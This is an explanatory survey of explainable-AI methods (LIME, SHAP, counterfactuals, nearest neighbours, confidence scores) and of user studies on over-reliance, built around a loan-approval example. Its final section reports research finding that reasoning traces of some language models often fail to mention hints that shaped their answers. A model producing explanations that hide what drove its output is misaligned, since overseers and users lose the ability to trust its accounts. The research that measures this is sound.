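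People trusted the explanations based on ingredients more, but did worse with them when the AI was wrong. In those cases, people in the real task gave the right answer 48 percent of the time with ingredients and 63 percent of the time with similar meals. The proxy task did not reveal this difference, since people predicted the AI equally well with both kinds of explanation. Each person in the real task saw only about three wrong recommendations per kind, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

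Predicting an AI's output may differ from making a real decision with its advice because people can't predict the AI without studying its explanations, whereas a decision-maker can accept the advice and skip the explanation. A prediction test can still show whether a loan officer understands a lending model, but not whether the officer will use that understanding with a queue of applications waiting.

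Even asking people to describe their reasoning can change how they use an explanation. When Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people think aloud during the real task, eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. Talking about the explanations probably made the participants pay more attention to them.

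## Feature highlights and confidence scores

Feature attributions, such as the SHAP chart for the loan applicant, are popular with people who build AI systems. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Seventy-one percent had used feature attribution, and between them they named 16 techniques. Two of the best known, LIME and SHAP, change a model's inputs and record how its output changes.

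### LIME: a simple formula around one case

A model can be too complicated to summarise as a whole and still behave simply on inputs similar to a given case. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, a method based on this idea. To explain how a program classified a text, LIME deletes words at random to make thousands of altered versions and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear formula, with one weight per word, to the model's outputs, counting versions closer to the original more heavily. For pictures, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels. The analyst limits how many words or patches the formula can use so that people can read it.

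Within that limit, LIME looks for the formula g that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The sum runs over the altered versions z. Here f(z) is the model's output, g(z) is the formula's output, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as z gets further from the original.

The loan applicant has only four versions, each combining a typical or actual income with a typical or actual debt. Suppose a version's weight is halved for each input changed to a typical value. The best formula then starts at 0.156 and adds 0.217 for income and 0.367 for debt. The total is 0.74 rather than the model's 0.75, because a formula that adds up separate effects can't reproduce the extra 0.10 that appears only when both inputs are unfavourable. If all four versions counted equally, income would get 0.20 and debt 0.35, so the scores depend partly on what the analyst counts as close.

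Ribeiro and colleagues point out other limits. A formula made of patches can't explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", since no single patch makes a photograph sepia. A linear formula also fits badly if the model behaves erratically even near the original case, although LIME can estimate and report how bad the fit is.

### SHAP: sharing out the credit

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. Here the players are income and debt, and the payoff is the rise from 0.20 to 0.75. Start with a typical applicant, switch in the real applicant's values one at a time, and credit each input with the change it causes. The credit depends on which input goes first, so SHAP averages over the possible orders:

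| Order | Credit to income | Credit to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15 | 0.75 − 0.35 = 0.40 |
| Debt first | 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.35 |

For a model with n inputs, the general formula for the contribution of input i is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the estimate when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have typical ones. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. An exclamation mark after a number means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to that number, and 0! is 1. With two inputs, the first bracket is always ½, so income gets ½ × 0.15 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.20, and debt gets ½ × 0.30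 + ½ × 0.40 = 0.35.

SHAP's contributions always add up to the whole difference, here 0.55, but LIME's may not. Calculating SHAP's contributions exactly for thirty inputs would take more than a billion estimates, so the software approximates them or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model. It also usually compares the applicant with a sample of past cases rather than one typical person, and a different sample can produce different bars.

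Saliency maps highlight features in images by colouring each pixel or region according to how much it affected the score for a particular label. Some methods calculate how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Others, such as LIME, cover parts of the image and measure how the score changes. On a chest X-ray, a saliency map can show that a network relied on a spot in the left lung, but not how the network interpreted the spot.

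None of these methods shows whether the model is right. The bars for the loan applicant add up to the estimate by design, so they would still do so if the bank had trained the model on faulty records.

The bars are also a poor guide to what would change the result. They split the joint effect of income and debt between the two features. The debt bar also measures the effect of the whole difference between a typical debt and this applicant's, so it doesn't show how much paying off half the debt would lower the estimate.

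### Data scientists who misread the charts

Professionals who work with models also have trouble with these charts. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Some saw charts from SHAP, and others saw charts from a generalised additive model. This kind of model adds up a separate curve for each input, so its charts show the model itself.

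The researchers had planted problems in the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed a problem with age, and on average the group found 2.5 of the six issues in the test. One participant saw the jump and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

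In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, only 5.6 percent could accurately describe the scores on the charts for single predictions, and 55 percent didn't understand them at all. Many mistook the scores for the model's predictions. About half of the participants saw charts with rearranged labels, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. They had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to deploy it. Participants couldn't explore the data themselves, which may have made problems harder to spot. More experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. Participants also read the additive model's charts better than SHAP's.

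This research is from 2020, but the more recent survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues gives little reason to think practice has improved much. Forty-four percent of respondents said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. More had chosen their method because it was easy to use (53 percent) or popular (47 percent) than because rigorous research supported it (29 percent). Three-quarters found explanations at least moderately helpful, though people who like such tools may have been more likely to answer the survey.

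### Highlights that made people agree

By 2020, several experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51 percent of the time on their own and 75 percent of the time with an AI's help, while the AI alone spotted them 87 percent of the time. In such a task, people can improve their results simply by agreeing with the AI more often.

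Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online, and after screening had about 100 in each condition. Each participant either judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from preparation material for the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the questions. Some people worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, which is the model's estimate of the chance that it is right. The rest also saw an explanation. For reviews this was usually a set of words highlighted by LIME, and for the logic questions it was a short argument written by a person.

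People were more accurate when they saw the AI's answer and confidence score. On beer reviews, accuracy rose from 82 to 89 percent, higher than either people or the AI achieved alone. Adding highlights for the AI's answer gave 88 percent, and none of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over the confidence score in any task. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

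Highlights chosen by a person made no significant difference to accuracy, although more people found them useful. When the AI was unsure, highlighting the evidence for both answers made people agree with it less often, but they didn't get significantly more of those cases right. In a sample of comments, 138 people mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning, and another 29 said they had used them to read faster.

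Nobody in the experiment saw the AI's answer without a confidence score, so the results can't show how much the score itself contributed.

### What a confidence score needs

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested confidence scores. Seventy-two people predicted whether someone in US census data earned more than $50,000, then chose between their own prediction and the AI's. When choosing, half of them saw how often the AI was right about similar people.

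The scores led people to trust the AI more selectively. People who saw them chose its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80 percent, while people who saw no scores chose it about equally often at every confidence level. But the scores did not make final predictions more accurate. People already mostly agreed with the AI when its confidence was high, and the cases where its confidence was low were hard for people too. People were also less accurate than the AI at every confidence level.

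In a second experiment, nine people saw SHAP bars instead of scores. Their choices did not follow the AI's confidence, and they were no more accurate than people who saw neither. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

A loan officer would run into the same difficulty. The officer who judged the 20 self-employed applicants alone got 16 right, compared with the model's 14. If the officer had got only 12 right, the total number of correct judgments would have fallen from 92 to 88, below the model's 90. A confidence score can show where the model is weak, but the officer still has to judge those cases better than the model for the total to improve.

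To do better, the officer usually needs to know something that the model doesn't, such as that the applicant is selling a house. Zhang and colleagues tried to create such an advantage by hiding marital status from one version of the AI and telling participants that they had this extra information. This made no difference to how much participants relied on the AI. But hiding marital status lowered the AI's accuracy on test data only from 84 to 83 percent, so knowing it probably gave participants little advantage. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people and the AI often made mistakes on different beer reviews and logic questions, which helps explain why they did better together.

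The score also has to be accurate, and it should tend to be higher for good advice than for bad. If an overconfident model gives all 100 applications a score of 95 percent, the officer can't tell from the scores which ones to examine. The same is true if a model is right 90 times out of 100 and always reports 90 percent, even though that model is perfectly calibrated.

Bansal and colleagues had to correct their AI's confidence scores using data they had set aside, because neural networks' scores often don't match their accuracy. After the correction, seven of the AI's eight mistakes on each set of 50 reviews were among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident. The eighth was among the 25 on which it was more confident, where a confidence score doesn't warn users of a mistake.

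### Newer experiments, including an explanation assistant

More recent research suggests that people often barely look at explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed the decisions of 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw advice from an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases, and made a final choice. Some also saw which facts had counted most towards the AI's advice, shown as highlights in the data table, a bar chart or written text.

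The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation to test whether people were paying attention, and 87 percent of those who reached it missed it. However, the case was easy and the AI agreed with everyone's initial choice, so people had little reason to read on. Across the study, people spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't.

When the AI disagreed with people, highlights did not significantly affect whether they switched to its answer. Bars and text made switching more likely, although the size of the effect was very uncertain. Bars and text were also tested in a later round of the experiment with a different AI, so the format may not be the only reason for the difference. People with no experience of AI who read the text switched 77 percent of the time when the AI was right and 73 percent when it was wrong, so the text hardly helped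 them tell good advice from bad.

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested whether people do better when they can ask for the explanations they want. They had 306 people judge ten loan applications before and after seeing advice from an AI that was right about seven of them. One group saw only the advice. A second could also explore a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP bars and the smallest change that would reverse the advice. Three more groups got the same explanations, each from a different chat assistant. The first assistant offered set questions, the second also related its explanations to the factors the user had considered important, and the third used GPT-4 to answer questions in the user's own words.

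The table shows how often people switched to correct advice after a wrong first answer (RAIR) and how often they rejected wrong advice after a correct first answer (RSR).

| Interface | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 0.35 | 0.57 | 62% |
| Dashboard | 0.50 | 0.29 | 65% |
| Chat, set questions | 0.60 | 0.23 | 67% |
| Chat, user's own factors | 0.52 | 0.26 | 64% |
| Chat, GPT-4 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 63% |

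All four interfaces significantly increased over-reliance. It was worst with GPT-4, where people kept a correct answer only about one time in nine. The evidence that explanations reduced under-reliance is weaker. Only the chat with set questions differed clearly from advice alone, and the overall result for RAIR missed He and colleagues' stricter significance threshold. Differences in accuracy were not significant, and every group did worse than the AI alone.

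People who felt they understood the AI better also tended to over-rely on it more. He and colleagues suspect that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth. That fits the results for GPT-4. Its users spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 for people who saw only advice, but they were the worst of the four groups with explanations at identifying the inputs that mattered most to the AI. The link between felt understanding and over-reliance is only a correlation, though. People generally inclined to trust automation reported better understanding and also over-relied more, so their disposition may explain part of the link. It's also unclear from the experiment which of the five kinds of explanation was responsible.

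A gap between felt and actual understanding also appears in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a review of 97 papers with user studies. Explanations generally made people feel they understood a model better, but had mixed effects when researchers tested that understanding.

### Where highlights have helped

In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw highlights for its answer were 5 percent more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could judge these reviews correctly on their own, and they learned after each answer whether it was right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people relied on the AI less after seeing it make obvious mistakes, however convincing the highlights were. A loan officer who waits years to find out whether a borrower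 repays wouldn't get such immediate feedback.

Highlights are more clearly useful for finding faults in a model before anyone relies on it. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that sorted online messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. It was right on 94 percent of test messages, but LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. Zhang and colleagues mention another well-known case, in which an explanation revealed that an image classifier was using snow in the background to tell huskies from wolves.

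These explanations were useful because people could recognise a bad reason without knowing the right answer. Anyone can see that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, and a single example is enough to raise doubts about the whole model. The bank's analysts could find a similar fault if the longest bar on a chart was for the application number. Mistakes about a single applicant are harder to catch this way, because the reasons given usually look sensible.

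## Examples, counterfactuals and descriptions of the whole system

The SHAP chart shows a loan officer which inputs raised one applicant's estimate. Some other explanations compare that applicant with someone else, such as a past borrower or an invented applicant with a smaller debt. Others describe how the model treats applicants in general. These explanations can show things the chart doesn't, such as whether the model has been wrong about similar people before.

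### Similar cases and typical cases

An example-based explanation shows other cases, usually from the data that the model learned from. Many systems show nearest neighbours, the past cases most similar to the current one. To find them, a program calculates the distance between the applicant x and each past borrower z:

d(x, z) = √( Σ [ (xⱼ − zⱼ) / sⱼ ]² )

The sum runs over the inputs j, such as income and debt, and sⱼ is the standard deviation of input j, a measure of how much it varies among borrowers. Dividing by sⱼ puts the inputs on a common scale; otherwise, a difference of $1,000 in income would outweigh a difference of 20 years in age. The program then displays the two or three borrowers with the smallest distances.

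Other systems show a prototype, a case that is typical of a whole category. A typical defaulter gives the officer a rough idea of whom the model classes as risky. Nearest neighbours are more useful for checking a particular recommendation, provided that the display includes both the model's estimate and what each borrower did. If the three nearest borrowers all had estimates close to 0.75, and two defaulted but one repaid, the officer learns that the model was wrong about someone much like this applicant and can look for what set that borrower apart. Without the outcomes, the officer sees only three more estimates near 0.75, which seem to support the applicant's estimate.

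The distance is calculated only from the model's inputs, so two applicants with the same figures count as identical even if one is about to sell a house. Mueller and colleagues warn that examples picked at random may not help at all, and recommend ones that clarify a category or its boundary. For instance, the officer would learn little from three defaulters with enormous debts about borrowers whose estimates are close to the 0.40 limit.

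### The smallest change that alters the output

Many different changes to an input could alter the output, so most methods for producing counterfactual explanations look for the smallest one. At the bank, that means finding an altered applicant x′ that makes d(x, x′) as small as possible while meeting this condition:

f(x′) ≤ 0.40

Here f(x′) is the model's estimate for the altered applicant, and d can be the distance above or simply the number of inputs changed. With only typical and actual values to choose from, there are three possible changes:

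| Change to the application | Estimate | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | Refuse |
| Typical income | 0.50 | Refuse |
| Typical debt | 0.35 | Lend |
| Typical income and typical debt | 0.20 | Lend |

Changing both inputs would also reverse the recommendation, but would change more than necessary. The counterfactual explanation is therefore that the system would have recommended lending if the applicant's debt had been typical.

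The SHAP chart lists both inputs, with 0.35 for debt and 0.20 for income, but doesn't show that changing the debt alone is enough to change the decision, while changing the income alone isn't. The counterfactual is more useful to an applicant who wants to try again, but it doesn't mention income, so the applicant could wrongly conclude that income made no difference.

A method that can use values between the applicant's and the typical ones may find a smaller change. If the estimate fell steadily as the debt shrank, it would reach 0.40 when the debt was seven-eighths of the way from the applicant's level to a typical one. The analyst also has to decide how to compare the sizes of different changes, such as whether $5,000 less debt is a bigger change than three more years in the same job. Unless the analyst rules out impossible changes, a 50-year-old may receive the explanation that being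 35 would have helped.

A counterfactual applicant is invented, so there is no record of whether that person repaid. The example therefore can't give a loan officer direct evidence of a past mistake, as a similar borrower who repaid can. It can still expose a strange rule, such as one that refuses an applicant who would have been approved in another postcode.

### Why examples may leave people freer to disagree

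In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud as they used an AI's advice. Half judged whether someone earned more than $50,000, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. They judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same cases again with the AI's answers, 10 of which were right. For eight cases they also saw feature scores from LIME, shown as bars or coloured words, and for the other eight, the two nearest neighbours, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer.

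With LIME, people did no better than they had alone, and they over-relied on the AI more. With the neighbours, they over-relied less and did better than either they or the AI had done alone. They can't have done this just by copying the neighbours' true answers, because copying would have made them right only about 60 percent of the time.

The recordings suggest why. Chen and colleagues identified three kinds of intuition that led people to override the AI. Some people had a strong view of the answer, like the participant who knew that truck drivers hauling private goods can earn a lot and so ignored a prediction of low income. Others objected to the evidence the AI used. One noticed that it had picked out "university" in a biography but missed "adjunct", a term for a part-time teacher. The third kind of intuition was about what an AI is likely to get wrong.

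The feature scores, shown as coloured words in the biography, interfered with the first kind of intuition. One participant described scanning the pink and the blue instead of reading. People were more likely to say they had a weak view of the answer when they had feature scores, and people with weak views tended to defer to the AI if they found nothing clearly wrong. The highlights could also lead someone to justify a doubtful answer. One participant saw the prediction "professor" alongside highlighted medical terms, decided the person could be a medical professor, and accepted the prediction. The neighbours were separate from the case, so people could form an opinion before looking at them. Poorly matched neighbours also gave people a reason to doubt the prediction.

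The experiment was small, and most participants had graduate degrees and experience with machine learning. The AI was also easier to beat than usual because the researchers deliberately included many of its mistakes. Thinking aloud may also have favoured the examples, as it seems to have done in Buçinca and colleagues' experiments on meals. However, people who worked silently in those experiments also did better with examples of similar meals when the AI was wrong.

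Examples are also promising for explaining how an AI classifies images. *Nearest-neighbor is more useful than feature attribution in improving human accuracy* reports a test in which 320 lay people and 11 experts classified images, including photographs of dog breeds, with an AI's help. Similar pictures helped more than heat maps, probably because anyone can see that a dog looks different from three examples of the breed the AI has named, whereas someone shown a heat map over its ears has to work out what is wrong with them. Examples are much harder to compare when they are rows of figures about past borrowers.

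### Experiments that compare several types

In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) compared four types of explanation with no explanation. One showed how important each input was, another showed how much each input contributed to a prediction, and the other two were nearest neighbours and counterfactuals. They had 782 people predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 people predict whether the main trees in an area were spruce or fir. Each person judged each of 32 cases before and after seeing the model's prediction. In a pilot study, 83 percent of people reported knowing more about reoffending than about forests.

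*Are Explanations Helpful?* tested whether explanations improved people's understanding of a model, helped them recognise when it was uncertain, and calibrated their trust in it. Feature contributions did best on the familiar task, while counterfactuals did not seem to improve calibration. On the unfamiliar task, many of the explanations failed to do these things. That makes sense if people judge explanations against what they already know. Someone with opinions about crime can object that a model gives too much weight to age, but few people know how much weight the slope of a hillside should get in identifying a spruce.

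The advantage of contributions over nearest neighbours conflicts with the results of Chen and colleagues. Their study had fewer participants, who were more technical and had to talk through every decision, so they probably benefited more from the examples than most people would.

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested more types of explanation but used an easier task. They gave 286 people short stories about imaginary characters, with multiple-choice questions that required common sense. A virtual assistant suggested an answer to each question and was right on 9 of the 14 main ones. Each participant saw one type of explanation or none. Afterwards, participants rated how well they could understand and use the assistant's explanations, on a scale from 30 to 210, and how much they trusted the assistant.

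| Type | What people saw | Explainability | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | How the story would have to change for the second-likeliest answer to win | 177 | 64.7 |
| Cases | Three earlier stories with their answers | 172 | 66.2 |
| Sentence | The most relevant feature, in words | 170 | 63.5 |
| Feature importance | A score for every feature | 167 | 61.8 |
| Expert vote | The percentage of experts who chose each answer | 166 | 60.5 |
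| Decision tree | A flow chart with three true-or-false checks | 164 | 61.0 |
| None | Only the suggestion | 158 | 63.1 |
| Probabilities | The chance that each answer was right | 145 | 61.3 |

People rated probabilities significantly lower than every other type of explanation. Counterfactuals were the only type they rated significantly higher than no explanation. Although people liked counterfactuals, the type of explanation made no significant difference to their trust, the accuracy of their decisions or how often they followed right or wrong suggestions.

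The low ratings for probabilities don't justify dropping confidence scores. People rated the expert votes 21 points higher, though these contained similar percentages, perhaps because the percentages were in a sentence instead of a table. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations gave no significant benefit beyond a confidence score.

Silva and colleagues also found that people who rated the assistant as more explainable answered slightly more questions correctly, and concluded that explainability improves performance. The correlation was weak (0.15), and performance could instead have affected the ratings. Participants saw the right answer after each question, along with a running score, so those who were doing well may have felt that they understood the assistant better.

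### Counterfactuals in a loan experiment

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) tested four types of explanation on loan applications with 288 people, most of whom had little experience of lending. One group worked without the AI, and another saw the AI's prediction, confidence and overall accuracy. Four more groups saw this information and one type of explanation: SHAP bars, three nearest neighbours, three counterfactuals or a rule.

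The rules came from a method called Anchors, which looks for conditions that are almost always enough to produce the same output, whatever the other inputs are. For the applicant at the bank, high debt would be enough, because the system refuses the loan at either level of income. The counterfactuals came from a program called DiCE, which shows people several different changes that would each lead to the other result.

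Everyone practised on eight applications, with feedback, and then judged eight more without it. The AI was right on five of those eight. Cau and Spano had expected the SHAP bars to improve accuracy most, but no type of explanation passed the test for accuracy that they had set in advance. Counterfactuals came closest, with a p-value of 0.0149 against a threshold of 0.01. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were really no effect.)

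Cau and Spano's figures suggest that counterfactuals helped people when the AI was wrong. The paper itself reported that they increased reliance when the AI was right, based on a further analysis that was not part of the original tests. But the main effect of counterfactuals on accuracy appears to apply to wrong advice, where they raised the odds of a correct decision by a factor of about 2.4. With right advice, a second effect of almost the same size cancelled it out. So people may have rejected more of the bad advice while following good advice about as often as they did without counterfactuals, which is what a loan officer needs. Confirming this would require a new experiment designed to test it.

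The counterfactuals had the most promising results, but people found them harder to understand than the SHAP bars. The nearest neighbours had no measurable effect, even though they looked almost the same on screen as the counterfactuals. This may be because the display showed the AI's predictions for the neighbours but not the true outcomes, so people could not see that the AI had been wrong about a similar applicant. Chen and colleagues did show the true answers.

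Examples can also increase over-reliance. Cau and Spano cite an earlier stock-trading experiment in which people over-relied on a confident but mistaken AI more when they saw examples than when they saw features or rules.

The loan experiment also tested whether explanations work better for people who enjoy hard thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. With explanations, high scorers were no more accurate than low scorers and found the task no easier. Both groups ranked the applicant's details as most important to their decisions, then the explanation, then the AI's prediction and other information about it. The task may have been too hard for the trait to matter, since participants made the right decision only about 52 percent of the time, close to guessing.

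### Seeing the whole model

A global explanation can be a page in a manual, a set of charts showing how each input affects the output on average, or the model itself, if it is simple enough. For example, a bank could use a formula with one weight for each input and show it on the officer's screen, so that the officer could calculate any estimate by hand.

Showing people how a model works may not help them notice its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments with 3,800 people, who saw models that behaved identically but had either few or many inputs and either visible or hidden workings. People who saw the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its outputs, but no better at following the model when it would have helped them. People who saw a model's workings were also worse at noticing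 and correcting its large mistakes.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded people. An officer who is busy multiplying weights may not check whether the result is absurd for this applicant. The finding suggests that the formula may not belong on the screen during every decision. It doesn't count against simple models in general, because analysts can still check a visible formula for faults before the bank adopts it.

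Other work suggests that global explanations are easier to understand than local ones. In an experiment by Wang, Yuan and Rau (2024), 48 people played a modified game of mahjong with an AI partner that gave global, deductive or contrastive explanations. Global explanations required the least mental effort, and people found them the easiest to understand. Each group had only 16 people, so chance differences between players could have affected the result.

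Local and global explanations can also serve different purposes. In Lamia Alam's research on medical diagnosis, local explanations affected immediate satisfaction, while global explanations affected people's final sense of understanding. *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, which reports two experiments with a simulated diagnostic system, notes that physicians use both, sometimes explaining how a disease or a diagnostic process works and sometimes justifying a diagnosis from symptoms and test results. They also use similar cases, analogies and images. Mueller and colleagues add that written reasons, which physicians often give, did not improve satisfaction with the simulated system, and suggest that pictures and examples may work better.

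### Knowing when to hand over a task

Global explanations can also change how people see their own abilities. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which professionals decided, case by case, whether to make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. They chose without seeing the AI's prediction. Before they started, some of them saw charts of how each input affected the AI's predictions on average, with three example cases to help them read the charts.

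In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents predicted the listing prices of apartments, and a prediction within 10 percent counted as correct. In the second, 200 people who worked in finance and insurance predicted whether borrowers had repaid loans, although the final analysis included only the 152 who had paid attention. Overconfidence in the table is the percentage-point difference between how often people expected to be right and how often they were.

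| | Estate agents, no charts | Estate agents, charts | Finance staff, no charts | Finance staff, charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 43.3 | 29.3 | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| Cases delegated | 41% | 54% | 53.5% | 59.1% |
| Combined result | Average error of €335,426 | Average error of €183,929 | 63.2% correct | 66.0% correct |

The charts made the professionals less sure of themselves, and they delegated more, but they did not get noticeably better at the task. Their opinion of the AI's accuracy hardly changed. Among the finance staff, confidence fell mainly in people who saw that the AI's logic differed from their own. For example, a loan officer who has never worried about new customers might see that the model gives a lot of weight to whether an applicant is new, and begin to doubt their own judgement of such applicants.

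The AI's average error was €113,524 when it made every prediction, so the estate agents would have done better by delegating everything. Almost anything that lowered their confidence would therefore have helped. Even an ideal agent, who delegated only the apartments that the AI was better suited to price, would have reduced the error only to €92,450. However, the agents with charts became better at choosing which apartments to keep. The average error on apartments they priced themselves fell from €477,712 to €289,856, and the researchers found no sign that the agents had learned to price apartments better.

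The second experiment gives clearer evidence that people learned where their judgment was weak. Confidence fell from 67.5 to 61.0 percent on loans that an earlier group had found difficult, and from 69.8 to 66.2 percent on loans that the earlier group had mostly judged correctly. The smaller fall moved confidence further from the earlier group's accuracy on those loans, which was 80.5 percent.

These results are compatible with the finding that visible models make mistakes harder to spot. The professionals studied the charts in advance and never had to evaluate the AI's advice, so the charts couldn't distract them from a bad recommendation or help them catch one. This fits the suggestion by Hoffman's group that people need global explanations mainly while learning to use a system. A bank could show its officers the charts during training and leave them off the screen afterwards.

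### Learning from failures

Training can also include the system's mistakes. In 2011 Shane Mueller and Gary Klein argued that people should learn about intelligent software by experience. As Mueller and colleagues describe the approach, users try out the system, see it succeed and fail, and learn the limits of what it can do reliably. The training uses individual cases but aims to help people understand the system as a whole.

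The lending model makes ten mistakes in 100 applications. Six involve self-employed people, who make up only a fifth of the applicants. An officer who reviewed all ten would probably notice the pattern and could start examining self-employed applicants more carefully. But seeing only mistakes might lead the officer to conclude that the model is usually wrong about the self-employed, when it is right about 14 of the 20. Reversing its advice for all 20 would reduce the correct decisions from 14 to 6. The officer needs to see the model's successes too, as Mueller and Klein recommended.

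Experiments on showing people a system's failures have been less encouraging than this example. In the study by Nourani and colleagues, seeing the system's weaknesses first led people to underestimate it. The debugging exercise tested by He, Bharos and Gadiraju, which is close to what Mueller and Klein had in mind, only made people rely on the AI less. In both studies, people seem to have learned that the system was worse than they had thought, but not when to expect its mistakes.

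Seeing the AI fail a few times may not even make people more cautious. In the loan experiment by Cau and Spano, the practice session included three applications the AI got wrong, and participants learned the true answer each time. In the main session, they still made the same decision as the AI in about 77 percent of the cases it got wrong. Three mistakes among eight varied applications are probably too few to reveal a pattern. Participants also had to find the pattern themselves, whereas a diagnosis such as "the model has no input for house sales" gives a loan officer something specific to check.

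### When the explanation itself is wrong

An AI can give correct advice with an incorrect explanation. *Imperfections of XAI* (2025), a study with 136 participants, found that incorrect explanations affected people's reliance on an AI and their joint performance with it. People's cognitive styles, their habitual ways of processing information, also influenced their decisions with different forms of explanation. Need for cognition, which made no difference in the loan experiment, measures how much people enjoy thinking rather than how they process information.

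Errors in counterfactuals can be especially harmful because people may act on them. If the bank wrongly told the applicant that a typical income would be enough, the applicant might take a second job, apply again and get another refusal, with an estimate of 0.50. An officer can easily catch this kind of error before the explanation goes out by entering the altered application and seeing what the model recommends. A global description is harder to check because it covers every applicant, and it may become false when the bank retrains the model.

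## Explanations written by language models

A bank has to run a separate method on its lending model to draw a SHAP chart or find a counterfactual. A language model, a program trained to produce text, can generate an explanation without one. If a loan officer asks it whether to lend, it usually gives a recommendation followed by supporting reasons in fluent prose. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) think this tendency probably comes from training, because people prefer longer answers and developers tune models to people's preferences. They also point out that such text gives reasons why the answer is correct, which may not be the reasons the model produced it.

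The officer might see any of these forms of text:

| Form | What it is | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The text a model produces before its answer | Two pages that compare debt with income, try a calculation, notice a slip and start again |
| Summary of a trace | A short version of that text | "Debts are high relative to income, so default is likely" |
| Post-hoc justification | An argument for the answer, written afterwards | A paragraph on why people with such debts often default |
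| Dual explanation | Arguments for and against the answer | The same paragraph, then one on why this applicant might repay |
| Cited source | A link or document that the reader can open | A link to the applicant's credit report |
| Expression of doubt | Words about how uncertain the answer is | "I can't tell how long the applicant will carry this debt" |

Readers can't always tell these forms apart. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries of the traces instead of the raw traces.

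### Whether a trace describes how the model reached its answer

A trace can leave out something that influenced the answer. It still looks like a record of the model's reasoning because it comes before the answer and the model draws on it when producing the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility (whether a text seems coherent to a reader) and from utility (whether it helps the reader achieve a goal). An explanation about debt could be plausible even if the assistant had recommended refusal mainly because of the applicant's postcode.

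Nobody can judge a trace's faithfulness just by reading it, so researchers change something in the input and check whether the trace mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model had used the hint. On average, the traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using it 25 percent of the time, and those of DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Both models are old, so these percentages may not hold for current ones.

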